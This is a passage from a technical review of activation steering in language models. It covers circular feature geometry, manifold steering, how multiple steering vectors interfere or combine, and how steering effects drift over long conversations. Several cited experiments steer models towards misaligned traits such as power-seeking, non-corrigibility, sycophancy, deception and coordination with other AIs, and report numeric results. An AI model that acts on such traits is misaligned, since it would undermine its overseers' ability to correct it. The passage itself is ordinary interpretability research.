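The most discussed counterexample to the strong form comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and examined the shapes the groups formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" was shifted slightly from Monday towards Tuesday.

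They then tested whether models use the circle by asking questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" They moved the model's state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the state with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole state from a question about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, which is about chance, so a model can evidently have this kind of representation without being able to compute with it.

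On the circle of weekdays, adding one fixed vector can move activations towards Friday from any starting day, but no fixed vector can move every day one day later. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday. A difference of means for "one day later" would be zero, because it subtracts the average of the seven days from the average of the days that follow them, which are the same seven days. A rotation would work, but it adds a different vector to each day.

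"Go on to the next step of the plan" is an instruction of the same kind. If a model represented the steps as equally spaced points on a straight line, adding one vector could move it from any step to the next. If the points lay on a curve, a vector that worked at one step would fail at some others.

Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that "linear" should never have meant "one-dimensional". He defines a representation as linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature has a longer vector. Each day on the circle can meet both conditions, since it has its own direction from the centre. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say they call the circle "non-linear" only because it needs two dimensions. The concentric shells in recurrent networks are harder to fit to Olah's definition, because their distance from the centre presumably represents a token's position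 rather than a feature's strength.

The choice of definition matters little for steering. Whether or not the circle counts as linear, adding one vector can select Friday, but no single vector can shift every day to the next.

### Straight and curved paths

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what happens when a model's state lies between those for two weekdays. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same kind of weekday question, averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space.) Then they replaced the model's state with points between two days' averages, along either the curve or a straight line.

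Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some of the tasks, unrelated words had more probability near the middle of the line than any single answer of the right kind. The researchers added up how far the outputs along each path strayed from those the model gives without intervention. For weekdays, the total was 0.93 on the line and 0.34 on the curve. Months, letters and ages showed a similar gap, and the line's total was about 2.8 times as large on average.

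The circle cannot be the whole explanation. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday crosses the angles for Wednesday and Thursday. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's state to points inside the circle, the answer followed the angle, so on a flat circle the days should still have appeared in order. Wurgaft and colleagues worked in 64 dimensions and much closer to the output, where each day probably has components outside the circle's plane. A point halfway between Tuesday and Friday would contain half of Tuesday's components, half of Friday's, and little of Wednesday's.

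Both paths also end at the same point, so steering along the straight line is enough to make the model answer "Friday". The curve matters when someone varies the steering strength to adjust the output gradually and expects half strength to produce a halfway result.

A second experiment comes closer to meeting two requirements at once. The researchers gave the model long sequences of words produced by a random walk on a hidden 5 × 5 grid, and the model worked out the grid's layout from them. By steering along a curved surface fitted to the model's activations, they could change the row of its position on the grid while hardly changing the column, and vice versa. Straight-line steering jumped between the endpoints here as well. It did the same in a small network that predicts video of a car on a hill, where the halfway images showed the car blurred or in an ambiguous position.

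To fit such a surface, however, the experimenter has to know in advance how the values are ordered. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered only the answer itself, usually a single word. They left intermediate quantities, which the model uses to reach an answer, for future work. The 220 euros remaining after the flight would be one such quantity.

### Different directions in different regions

A steering vector averages over many contexts, and the best direction might differ between them. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in Llama 3.2 1B, using examples about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They clustered the activations of the non-corrigible examples and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed considerably from the overall vector and formed distinct groups. Some of this variation could come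 from the procedure, which groups examples by their non-corrigible activations and then subtracts those same activations to compute the vectors.

Their alternative to a fixed vector maps the activations into a space that includes products of their values, moves in a straight line there, and maps the result back. The resulting change to the activations varies in direction and size with the model's current state. The table compares this curved method with ordinary difference-of-means steering. The first four rows show the percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer. The others show the rise in a trait score out of 100, assigned by another language model.

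| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
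| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

The curved method did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. For open-ended answers, straight steering did better on three of the four traits in Llama, and by a wide margin for rudeness. In Phi, straight steering moved none of the multiple-choice behaviours by more than three points, although it worked well for the open-ended traits. The baseline may be this weak partly because of the layer or the vectors, so the 93.4 is hard to attribute to curvature alone. Straight steering also did better on corrigibility in Llama, the case in which Raval and colleagues showed that the best direction differs between regions.

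Braun provides more direct evidence that agreement between examples matters. He compared the activation differences of individual training pairs on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B. Their average steered more reliably when the differences pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along that average. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a linear direction approximates the behaviour poorly. But he also found that different prompt formats gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, and that these worked about equally well overall. It may therefore be wrong to expect a behaviour to have one true direction that a better method would find.

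### Leaving the region the model can decode

Strong steering often damages the output, possibly because it pushes activations outside the region that the later layers were trained on. During training, those layers receive only the activations that earlier layers produce, which occupy a small part of the activation space.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They write two answers to each prompt, one with the wanted trait and one with its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. Utility measures the total probability of the two, on the same kind of scale. As the steering strength m grows, preference at first rises in a straight line, then bends and levels off, while utility peaks near zero strength and falls on both sides. The formula for preference is

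preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b

where α is how well the vector lines up with the trait, β and b describe the starting point, and D(m) is the share of the signal that later layers can still decode. Utility follows D(m) alone.

Suppose α = 1, β = b = 0 and D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/16). Strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 then give preferences of 0.94, 1.6, 2 and 1.6. Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 doubles the push but reduces the readable fraction of it from 1/2 to 1/5, so the preference falls.

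The formula fits the measured curves closely on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, usually explaining more than 95 per cent of the variation. It fits about as well when a low-rank adapter or a direct change to the weights replaces the vector, so the trade-off is not specific to steering. But D has three adjustable parameters on each side of zero, and many smooth curves would fit a rise followed by a bend. Xu and colleagues infer, rather than measure, the distance from the usual region. Their utility score would also fall if the model moved to a third answer that was also good.

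The weekday experiment supports the idea more directly. Both ends of the straight path were ordinary states, but the outputs between them became unnatural, so a state can leave the usual region without an especially large push. A contaminated vector could cause a different kind of damage by moving the model to a readable state with the wrong meaning. The toy vector that raised travel and lowered formality would do this at any strength.

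### From features to goals

Even if the strong form were true and every concept in the trip request had its own direction, the model would still need some way to record who does what. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, adding the vectors for "duck" and "capybara" gives the same sum whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck. Likewise, the sum of "Bob", "Ann", "travels" and "gets the email" is the same for the right request and the one with Bob and Ann swapped.

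A network can record who has which role and remain linear if it has a separate matrix for each role. If T marks the traveller and E marks the person who gets the email, a request for Bob to travel and Ann to get the email is T·Bob + E·Ann, which differs from the reverse, T·Ann + E·Bob. Suppose Bob is (1, 0), Ann is (0, 1), and T writes to the first two numbers of a four-number state and E to the last two. The request is then (1, 0, 0, 1) and its reverse is (0, 1, 1, 0). In such a network, adding a fixed vector, here (−1, 1, 1, −1), could change who travels and who gets the email.

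This vector would swap Bob and Ann in one direction only, and it would not work for two other colleagues. Added to the reversed request, it gives (−1, 2, 2, −1), which doesn't validly assign either person to a role. A swap that worked from either starting order would be a two-way mapping, like those that the rank-one theorem excludes in its simplified setting. A sparse autoencoder would probably list "Bob as traveller" and "Bob as recipient" as unrelated features, so a researcher looking for "Bob" might steer with the wrong one. Each filled role also increases the number of active features, which makes linear reading harder.

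Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether language models work like this. Models may instead keep the people and their roles at separate tokens and connect them with arbitrary labels. A direction would then mean something like "the person with label 3", and adding it would not specify a particular person.

Curvature is a smaller obstacle when a steering vector only has to select one option. On the circle of days of the week, Friday lies in one direction from the centre, and a push in that direction leads to Friday from almost any other day. If possible activities lie on a curved surface and searching for flights is one point on it, a single vector may be enough to make the assistant start searching. A weaker push might then produce something odd or a different activity, rather than a less thorough search.

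## Experiments on text: one vector and several at once

If a network already represents a trait as a fairly consistent direction, one vector should often be enough to select it. Most steering experiments on text test this with one trait at a time. Fewer experiments add several vectors together, which is the simplest way to try to build a goal with several parts.

### One vector at a time

Bas and Novak used the same method to steer 50 very different behaviours, which makes their tests a useful baseline. For each behaviour, they added a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed that behaviour.

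| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for formatting rules were mixed. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at writing in capitals.

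As steering strength increased, trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and at least 78.6 under prompting, so a steered model often displayed the trait without addressing the question. The ranking in the table is also less secure than it looks, because when Bas and Novak varied the strength, stock characters and formatting rules reached the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower.

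Averages hide how often a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the same model and 36 multiple-choice datasets as Braun and checked the effect on each question separately. On about a third of the questions, the vector made the model favour the wanted answer less. The share ranged from 3 per cent on some datasets to 50 per cent on others, where the vector was as likely to work against the wanted answer as for it.

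Here too, steering was more likely to succeed when the training pairs agreed, meaning that their activation differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which is about 18° from each. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which is about 72° from each. This second average can still be added to the activations, but it describes neither pair well.

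How far apart the positive and negative examples were also predicted success. Bas and Novak found no such relation (a correlation of −0.045 across their 50 behaviours), but they measured separation differently. They used the gap between the two averages, while Braun and colleagues divided that gap by the spread of the examples around each average. The spread matters because two sets of examples with averages 10 units apart overlap heavily if the spread is 10, while sets with averages 2 units apart hardly overlap if the spread is 0.5.

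*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classifies steering failures by their geometry. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures across three families of test cases, the prompt's own activation pointed away from the steering vector. The paper's interpretation is that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. The activation may instead have started too far in the opposite direction for the steering to overcome, in which case stronger steering might have worked.

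This unreliability compounds when a goal needs several vectors. If each of two vectors pushes the right way on two-thirds of prompts, and their failures are independent, both push the right way on only 44 per cent. With three such vectors, the figure is 30 per cent. This calculation optimistically assumes that the vectors do not interfere with each other.

### Thirty-six writing traits

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector's layer and strength to maximize the trait while keeping coherence at or above 75 out of 100, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

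Six traits were among the ten best for steering in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten worst in both: rhyme, screenplay form, tweet style, question-and-answer form, third-person narration and conditional expressions. Some traits worked well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering works best for traits that shape the whole text and match how models commonly write, and worst for unconventional traits that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme at the ends of lines.

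This explanation suits rhyme better than some of the others. Screenplay form affects every line, while capitals for emphasis affect only a few words. How familiar a format is to the model may matter more than how much of the text it affects, since chat models often write numbered steps unprompted and rarely write screenplays. Rhyme and screenplay form also require parts of the text to fit one another. The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first, and adding a constant vector does not specify that relation, so the model has to supply it.

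Two of the traits are less like structured goals than their names suggest. The step-by-step vector makes the model lay out its answer in steps, but the content of those steps comes from the model. "Conditional expressions" means writing sentences with "if" and "then", which a model could do without following any conditions.

Subbiah and colleagues derived the vectors from short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" and then applied them to summaries and emails from PLUME, a benchmark for matching a user's writing preferences. Many traits weakened, more of them in summaries than in emails. Header structure and second-person narration transferred badly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger, perhaps because a summary is already short. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short-question task from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so some of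 the differences may come from the change of judge and scale.

They compared four ways of combining vectors:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at a different layer.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
- **Unit norm:** rescale the vectors to length one, average them and multiply the result by a single shared strength.

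When two traits had different best layers, the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods used those layers, as in the second method. The table shows the average trait score for pairs of traits on the original kind of question. The figures in brackets are the changes from steering each trait alone.

| Method | Qwen, trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
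| Orthogonalised | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

Every method lost more than 15 points. The methods that add both vectors at or near full strength damaged the text. The unit-norm method kept the text coherent but expressed the traits weakly, except in Qwen at layer 20. Even there, one trait tended to dominate, with the two traits in a pair averaging 63.0 and 49.7.

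On the summaries and emails, Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors. Trait expression fell under every method as they added more, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. For the unit-norm method, averaging the vectors causes part of this decline. If the vectors are perpendicular, each trait gets half of the shared strength with two vectors and a quarter with four. The averaged vector also gets shorter, which would explain why coherence rose as they added traits. Subbiah and colleagues suggest retuning the shared strength for each number of traits, so the results with four vectors probably understate how well this method can work.

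### How two vectors interfere

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how far their directions agree: 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Take two vectors v and w of length one with a cosine of 0.5, and add both at strength 1. The push along v is

(v + w)·v = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

and the push along w is also 1.5. Each trait gets half as much again as the experimenter intended. If a strength of 1 was already at the top of the inverted U, the combination goes past it.

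Reducing both strengths to 2/3 restores a push of 1 along each vector. Subbiah and colleagues instead orthogonalised by subtraction, which corrects the push along only one vector. Replacing w with w − 0.5v gives a total push of 1 along v but 1.25 along w.

The problem is worse when the experimenter wants to raise one trait and lower the other. Adding v and subtracting w gives a push of only 0.5 along v and −0.5 along w, because each vector cancels half of the other's effect. To get the full push in both directions, the experimenter has to double both strengths.

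In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found cosines between steering vectors for conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B ranging from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic). With a cosine of −0.45, adding both vectors at strength 1 leaves a push of only 0.55 along each. Among vectors for a separate set of personality traits, the longest in one early layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate a plain sum.

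Ghasemi and colleagues also measured the effect on behaviour, using a score that is positive only if every target trait improves. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B with plain addition, the score was +2.54 for one tone, +0.26 for two and −0.07 for three.

Choosing better strengths would help only if some weighted sum of the single vectors is the right vector for the combination. Zai, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) by extracting vectors for pairs of traits directly. The traits were styles of thinking from Jung's typology, such as exploring possibilities or checking logic. For each pair, the researchers had the model play the ten fictional characters with the highest combined scores and the ten with the lowest, and took the difference of means. They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors closest to this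 joint vector.

With the joint vector's length set to 1, the part that no weighted sum of the two single vectors could reproduce had an average length of 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma. A remainder of 0.38 means that the two single vectors account for about 86 per cent of the joint vector's squared length. Weighted sums of vectors for unrelated traits left remainders of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38 respectively.

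The missing part could be something specific to the combination or noise from using only ten characters at each end. Zai and colleagues did not check whether the best weighted sum steers as well as the joint vector, so the effect on steering of leaving this part out is unknown.

### Whether perpendicular vectors are enough

In the calculation above, a cosine of zero removes the interference entirely. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that near-orthogonality (a cosine close to zero) makes vectors combine well in practice.

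They steered four models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to answer English questions in another language. They paired each language vector with a conciseness vector and, separately, with a vector for a safety-related attribute. They added each vector at the layer that suited it, which was earlier for language than for the other two. The score was the harmonic mean of success on each attribute and relevance to the question, so failure on any part lowered it sharply.

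Pairing language with the safety-related attribute scored higher on average than a prompt in all four models. Pairing language with conciseness mostly scored lower than the prompt, and the results varied more between languages. All the cosine similarities were close to zero, but language and conciseness overlapped slightly in the late layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the weaker results.

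The evidence for this is thin, and they describe it as preliminary. The overlap appears in late layers, but both vectors were added in earlier ones. It is also larger for languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length. The two comparisons with prompting are also not equally demanding, because models readily follow a request for a short answer in German, while safety training makes them resist prompts for the other attribute.

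The standard for success is also fairly loose. For example, the paper presents one answer about vaccines as successful even though it contains the ungrammatical German "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit".

Even when vectors are nearly orthogonal and so barely overlap, their effects can interfere in later layers. Suppose a later unit switches on when the sum of two numbers in the state exceeds 1. One vector adds 0.6 to the first number, and an orthogonal vector adds 0.6 to the second. The unit switches on only when both vectors are added.

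### Orthogonalised vectors

Closely related traits are harder to steer together. In Llama 2 7B, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues found a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs (*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, 2026). In some agents, the vectors for several traits lie almost along one axis. At a cosine of 0.87, adding one unit-length vector and subtracting the other gives only 13 per cent of the intended push along each. The full push would need strengths of about 7.7 and a combined vector almost four times as long as either one alone, which may well damage the text.

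The method gives the model's state one coordinate for each trait and sets those coordinates to chosen values without changing the rest of the state. How far the state moves depends on where it started, so the method no longer adds a fixed vector.

Their main example is a therapy assistant that should be warm without being sycophantic. Unsteered, the model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering against sycophancy lowered it to 46.0 but also cut warmth to 26.5. When the researchers also steered towards warmth in the ordinary way, sycophancy was 51.5 and warmth was 30.0. The new method gave the same sycophancy score but raised warmth to 43.0, still well below the unsteered score.

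They also measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of another. Across ten pairings of closely related traits, this variation averaged 1.508 under plain addition and 0.827 under the new method. The variation in wealth-seeking as they changed myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) also fell, from 0.571 to 0.223, although the cosine between those two vectors is only 0.028, which leaves almost nothing to orthogonalise. Setting the coordinates one after the other, without orthogonalising, worked about as well for this pair. The improvement here therefore came from setting values rather than adding a constant, and nearly perpendicular vectors did interfere under plain addition.

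Orthogonalising has a clearer benefit for closely related traits. Without it, setting the second trait partly undoes the first. The average variation was 0.975 for a trait set first and 0.355 for a trait set second. With orthogonalisation, the order makes no difference.

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates the part of the state that lies in the space spanned by the trait vectors towards a combined target. It skips tokens that already point the right way on every trait. On the conversational tones in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored +2.94 for one trait, +0.92 for two and +0.24 for three. It scored higher than plain addition for both two and three traits.

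### Jointly trained gates

Another remedy keeps the directions but varies their strengths with the text. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gives each vector a gate that computes its strength as w·h + b, where h is the model's current state and w and b are learned. Apart from the constant b, the gate and its vector together work like a rank-one adapter.

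The researchers first trained a gate for each attribute separately. They then trained the gates for each combination together, with every vector active, on text showing all the required attributes. They tested nine models on 126 pairings of a language with a behaviour, such as formality, humour or step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| First gate frozen, second trained alongside it | 78.3 |
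| Prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

With language plus two behaviours, jointly trained gates still scored at least 80 on every model.

Separately trained gates do worse because each one acts on a state that the other vector has already changed, which never happened in its training. Joint training made the gates in Llama 3.1 8B apply larger strengths at the same time, often with opposite signs. The strengths had the same sign 71 per cent of the time before joint training and 39 per cent afterwards. Successful combination therefore often meant adding one vector while subtracting the other, which is impossible with two fixed positive strengths. The vectors had low cosine similarity from the start, so most of the difficulty lay in the strengths.

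Gating also damaged general knowledge less than steering at constant strength did. On four standard tests with two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7 per cent without steering, 63.9 per cent with jointly gated pairs and 41.6 per cent with pairs at constant strength.

Fixed vectors could probably do better than the 49.6 scored with constant strengths, because Gurgurov and colleagues applied the same strength at every layer, whereas Kang and colleagues chose one suitable layer for each vector. The gates also need new training for every combination of attributes, on text that already combines them. A small amount of training can therefore make a model's vectors work together, but this doesn't show that a goal can be built from existing vectors without that training.

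### Steering tokens and a learned "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained how to combine behaviors separately from the behaviors themselves. A steering token is a trained vector placed after the prompt as if it were a word, so it resembles a short prefix more than a steering vector.

The researchers made one token for each behaviour, training it until the frozen model answered as it would with a written instruction. They then froze these tokens and trained an "and" token to go between two of them. To request a Spanish answer of 10 to 50 words, they put the Spanish token, the "and" token and the length token after the user's question.

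A program can check each of the 15 behaviours, which include the language, the number of words and the use of capitals. The "and" token was trained without four of them, including German and title case, and without any combination of three behaviours. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement, for combinations that included at least one of those four.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
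|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vectors | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Merged low-rank adapters | 44.8 | 17.6 |
| Steering tokens placed side by side | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens joined by the learned "and" | 76.9 | 59.6 |
| Learned "and" plus written instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 |

With the same behaviour tokens, the model's output met three requirements 33.2 per cent of the time when the tokens were placed side by side and 59.6 per cent of the time when they were combined with the learned "and" token. The behaviour tokens did not change, so the gain must come from how the "and" token joins them. The "and" token also worked for behaviours and numbers of requirements it was not trained on, which is better evidence of a general way of combining behaviours than a gate trained separately for each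 pair provides.

The near-zero scores for ordinary steering vectors are harder to interpret. These vectors are poorly suited to producing exact word counts, but the steering may simply have been too strong, since a judge rated the quality of their few successful answers at only 1.1 out of 5.

Whether the learned "and" beats written instructions depends on the model. With three behaviours, it scored 39.5 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 40.2 per cent for instructions, and it also trailed on OLMo and Gemma. Combining the learned "and" with written instructions gave the best result on six of the seven models. The order of the behaviours also affected accuracy, although "and" should not depend on it. For three behaviours on Qwen3-8B, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders averaged 25.5 points with the learned "and" and 18.1 with written instructions.

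### Side by side, but not in order

Nearly all the attributes in these experiments can hold at the same time and throughout an answer. For example, a reply can be in German, brief and formal from beginning to end. Steering such attributes is enough to control the manner of the email to Ann, but the trip request also specifies an order and a condition. Most of the tests also score single answers, so they do not show whether an effect fades over several turns.

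A sum of vectors loses the order of steps, just as it loses who has which role, so "book, then email" and "email, then book" give the same vector. Adding the vectors at different layers makes the two orders distinct, but the layers are stages in producing each token rather than steps in a plan. An experimenter could switch from one vector to the other when the booking is complete, but then the experimenter would be keeping track of the plan instead of the model.

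Gates could in principle handle a condition. For example, a gate on a vector for asking permission could open when the model's state shows that every fare is over budget. Gurgurov and colleagues trained their gates on attributes that applied to the whole answer, so their results do not show whether a gate can learn to do this.

A more direct experiment could train a "then" steering token in the same way as the "and" token, using written instructions of the form "first do this, then do that". A fair test would use the same two behaviours in both orders and count an answer as correct only if it followed the order requested. Radevski and colleagues averaged accuracy over all orders of the tokens and treated sensitivity to order as a weakness. That is right for "and", but a "then" token would have to be sensitive to order to work.

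## Experiments on long answers and conversations

After receiving the original request, the travel assistant reads several pages of fares and hotel listings before it emails Ann. A vector meant to influence that email must still work after thousands of tokens. In the experiments above, researchers mostly tuned the steering strength on single short answers. Results from longer tests differ on whether the effect fades, partly because the studies test different things.

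### Three causes of drift

The vector's influence can accumulate. A transformer caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them when it generates a new one. If steering changes every generated token, the cache includes those changes, so the vector affects each new token both directly and through attention to earlier tokens.

Suppose that in a toy layer, each steered token gets a direct push of 1, plus half of the average direct push in the text it reads. After an unsteered prompt of 100 tokens, the first new token gets a push of 1. After 100 steered tokens, half the text carries the direct push, so the next token gets 1.25. After 900 steered tokens, the next one gets 1.45. A real network has many such layers, so a steering strength that was safe for the first reply may be too high for the tenth. The generated text can add to the problem, because a model that has already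 repeated a phrase three times is likely to repeat it again.

The context can also outweigh the vector. In the office email example, a steering strength of 1 closed a gap of 2 between the scores for "meeting" and "flight", which made the two words equally likely. If ten more messages about meetings widen the gap to 8, the same vector leaves "meeting" with a probability of 99.8 per cent.

Finally, the direction's meaning can change if later layers use it differently after the conversation establishes a new subject or role.

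These causes should affect the text differently. If the problem is accumulation, the text degrades but still contains the concept. If the vector is outweighed, the text is fluent but lacks the concept, and stronger steering would help. If the direction's meaning has reversed, stronger steering makes things worse. Models also drift from their goals without steering, so a long test needs an unsteered comparison.

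### Ten turns and twenty turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards one of five concepts, such as islands or textures, for 20 turns. After an opening request, the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that made sense only given the earlier replies. They ran 30 conversations with each method. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply counted as a success if it scored at least 1 on both.

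Their own method tries to remove contamination from the steering vector. It takes the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all concepts, then keeps only the part that lies in a subspace where the target's examples vary and those of other concepts vary little. They still add a single direction at one layer. The table shows percentages of replies, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

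| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace method | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Fitted map at several layers | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

With difference-of-means steering, the replies mentioned the concept as often at the end as at the beginning, but they fell into repetitive loops. Accumulation would produce this pattern. With the system prompt, the text was fluent but mentioned the concept less often.

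The difference-of-means vector was a weak baseline. Only 65 per cent of the replies steered with it were fluent even in the opening turns, so its strength was probably too high. Xenos and colleagues chose the settings for every method on the first reply, and a lower strength might have worked for more turns. They also stopped rating relevance after the first reply, because the follow-up questions depended on earlier text. A model that mentioned islands in every reply without answering the user would have scored well.

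*DIAL* (2026) tested a different kind of steering in ten-turn conversations. A trained adapter computes a new steering direction and amount for each token from an instruction and the model's current state. For each concept, the researchers gave Gemma 2 9B ten unrelated requests in one conversation. They compared the steering adapter with an instruction in the first user message and with a low-rank adapter that received the concept in a line at the start of the model's first reply. Two language models rated how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Unsteered replies scored about 0.16.

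| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, concept restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Steering at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 (with the instruction as well) |

The effect of steering at every token weakened over the conversation but lasted longer than the effect of the instruction. This comparison somewhat overstates steering's advantage, because most of the instruction's effect disappeared between the first and second turns, when little text had built up. The second request was unrelated to the first, so the instruction could reasonably be read as applying only to the first. The system prompt in the 20-turn test explicitly covered every turn ("throughout your responses"), and its effect held up far better. Restating the instruction removes the ambiguity and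 also places it closer to the new response, so the large gain from restating does not show that the instruction's effect had faded with distance.

The steering adapter received the concept at every token, so it did not face this ambiguity. Its concept score over turns 2 to 10 was still 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone. It had been trained only on single replies. When the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests, the retrained adapter's overall score, which also covered fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. The original adapter's overall score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn. Much of the decay therefore came from unfamiliar contexts, and training could repair it. A difference of means taken from short prompts has the same weakness, and it has no comparable repair unless averaging over long conversations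 would provide one.

### Directions that change over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a direction keeps its meaning. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have answers that a conversation should not affect. The other questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), were about the subject of a particular conversation.

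The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. They then trained a linear probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Their first probe began to score false answers as factual when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The probe had perhaps learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on each generic question both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by their actual truth. The resulting direction separated true answers from false ones even when the model was meant to answer falsely.

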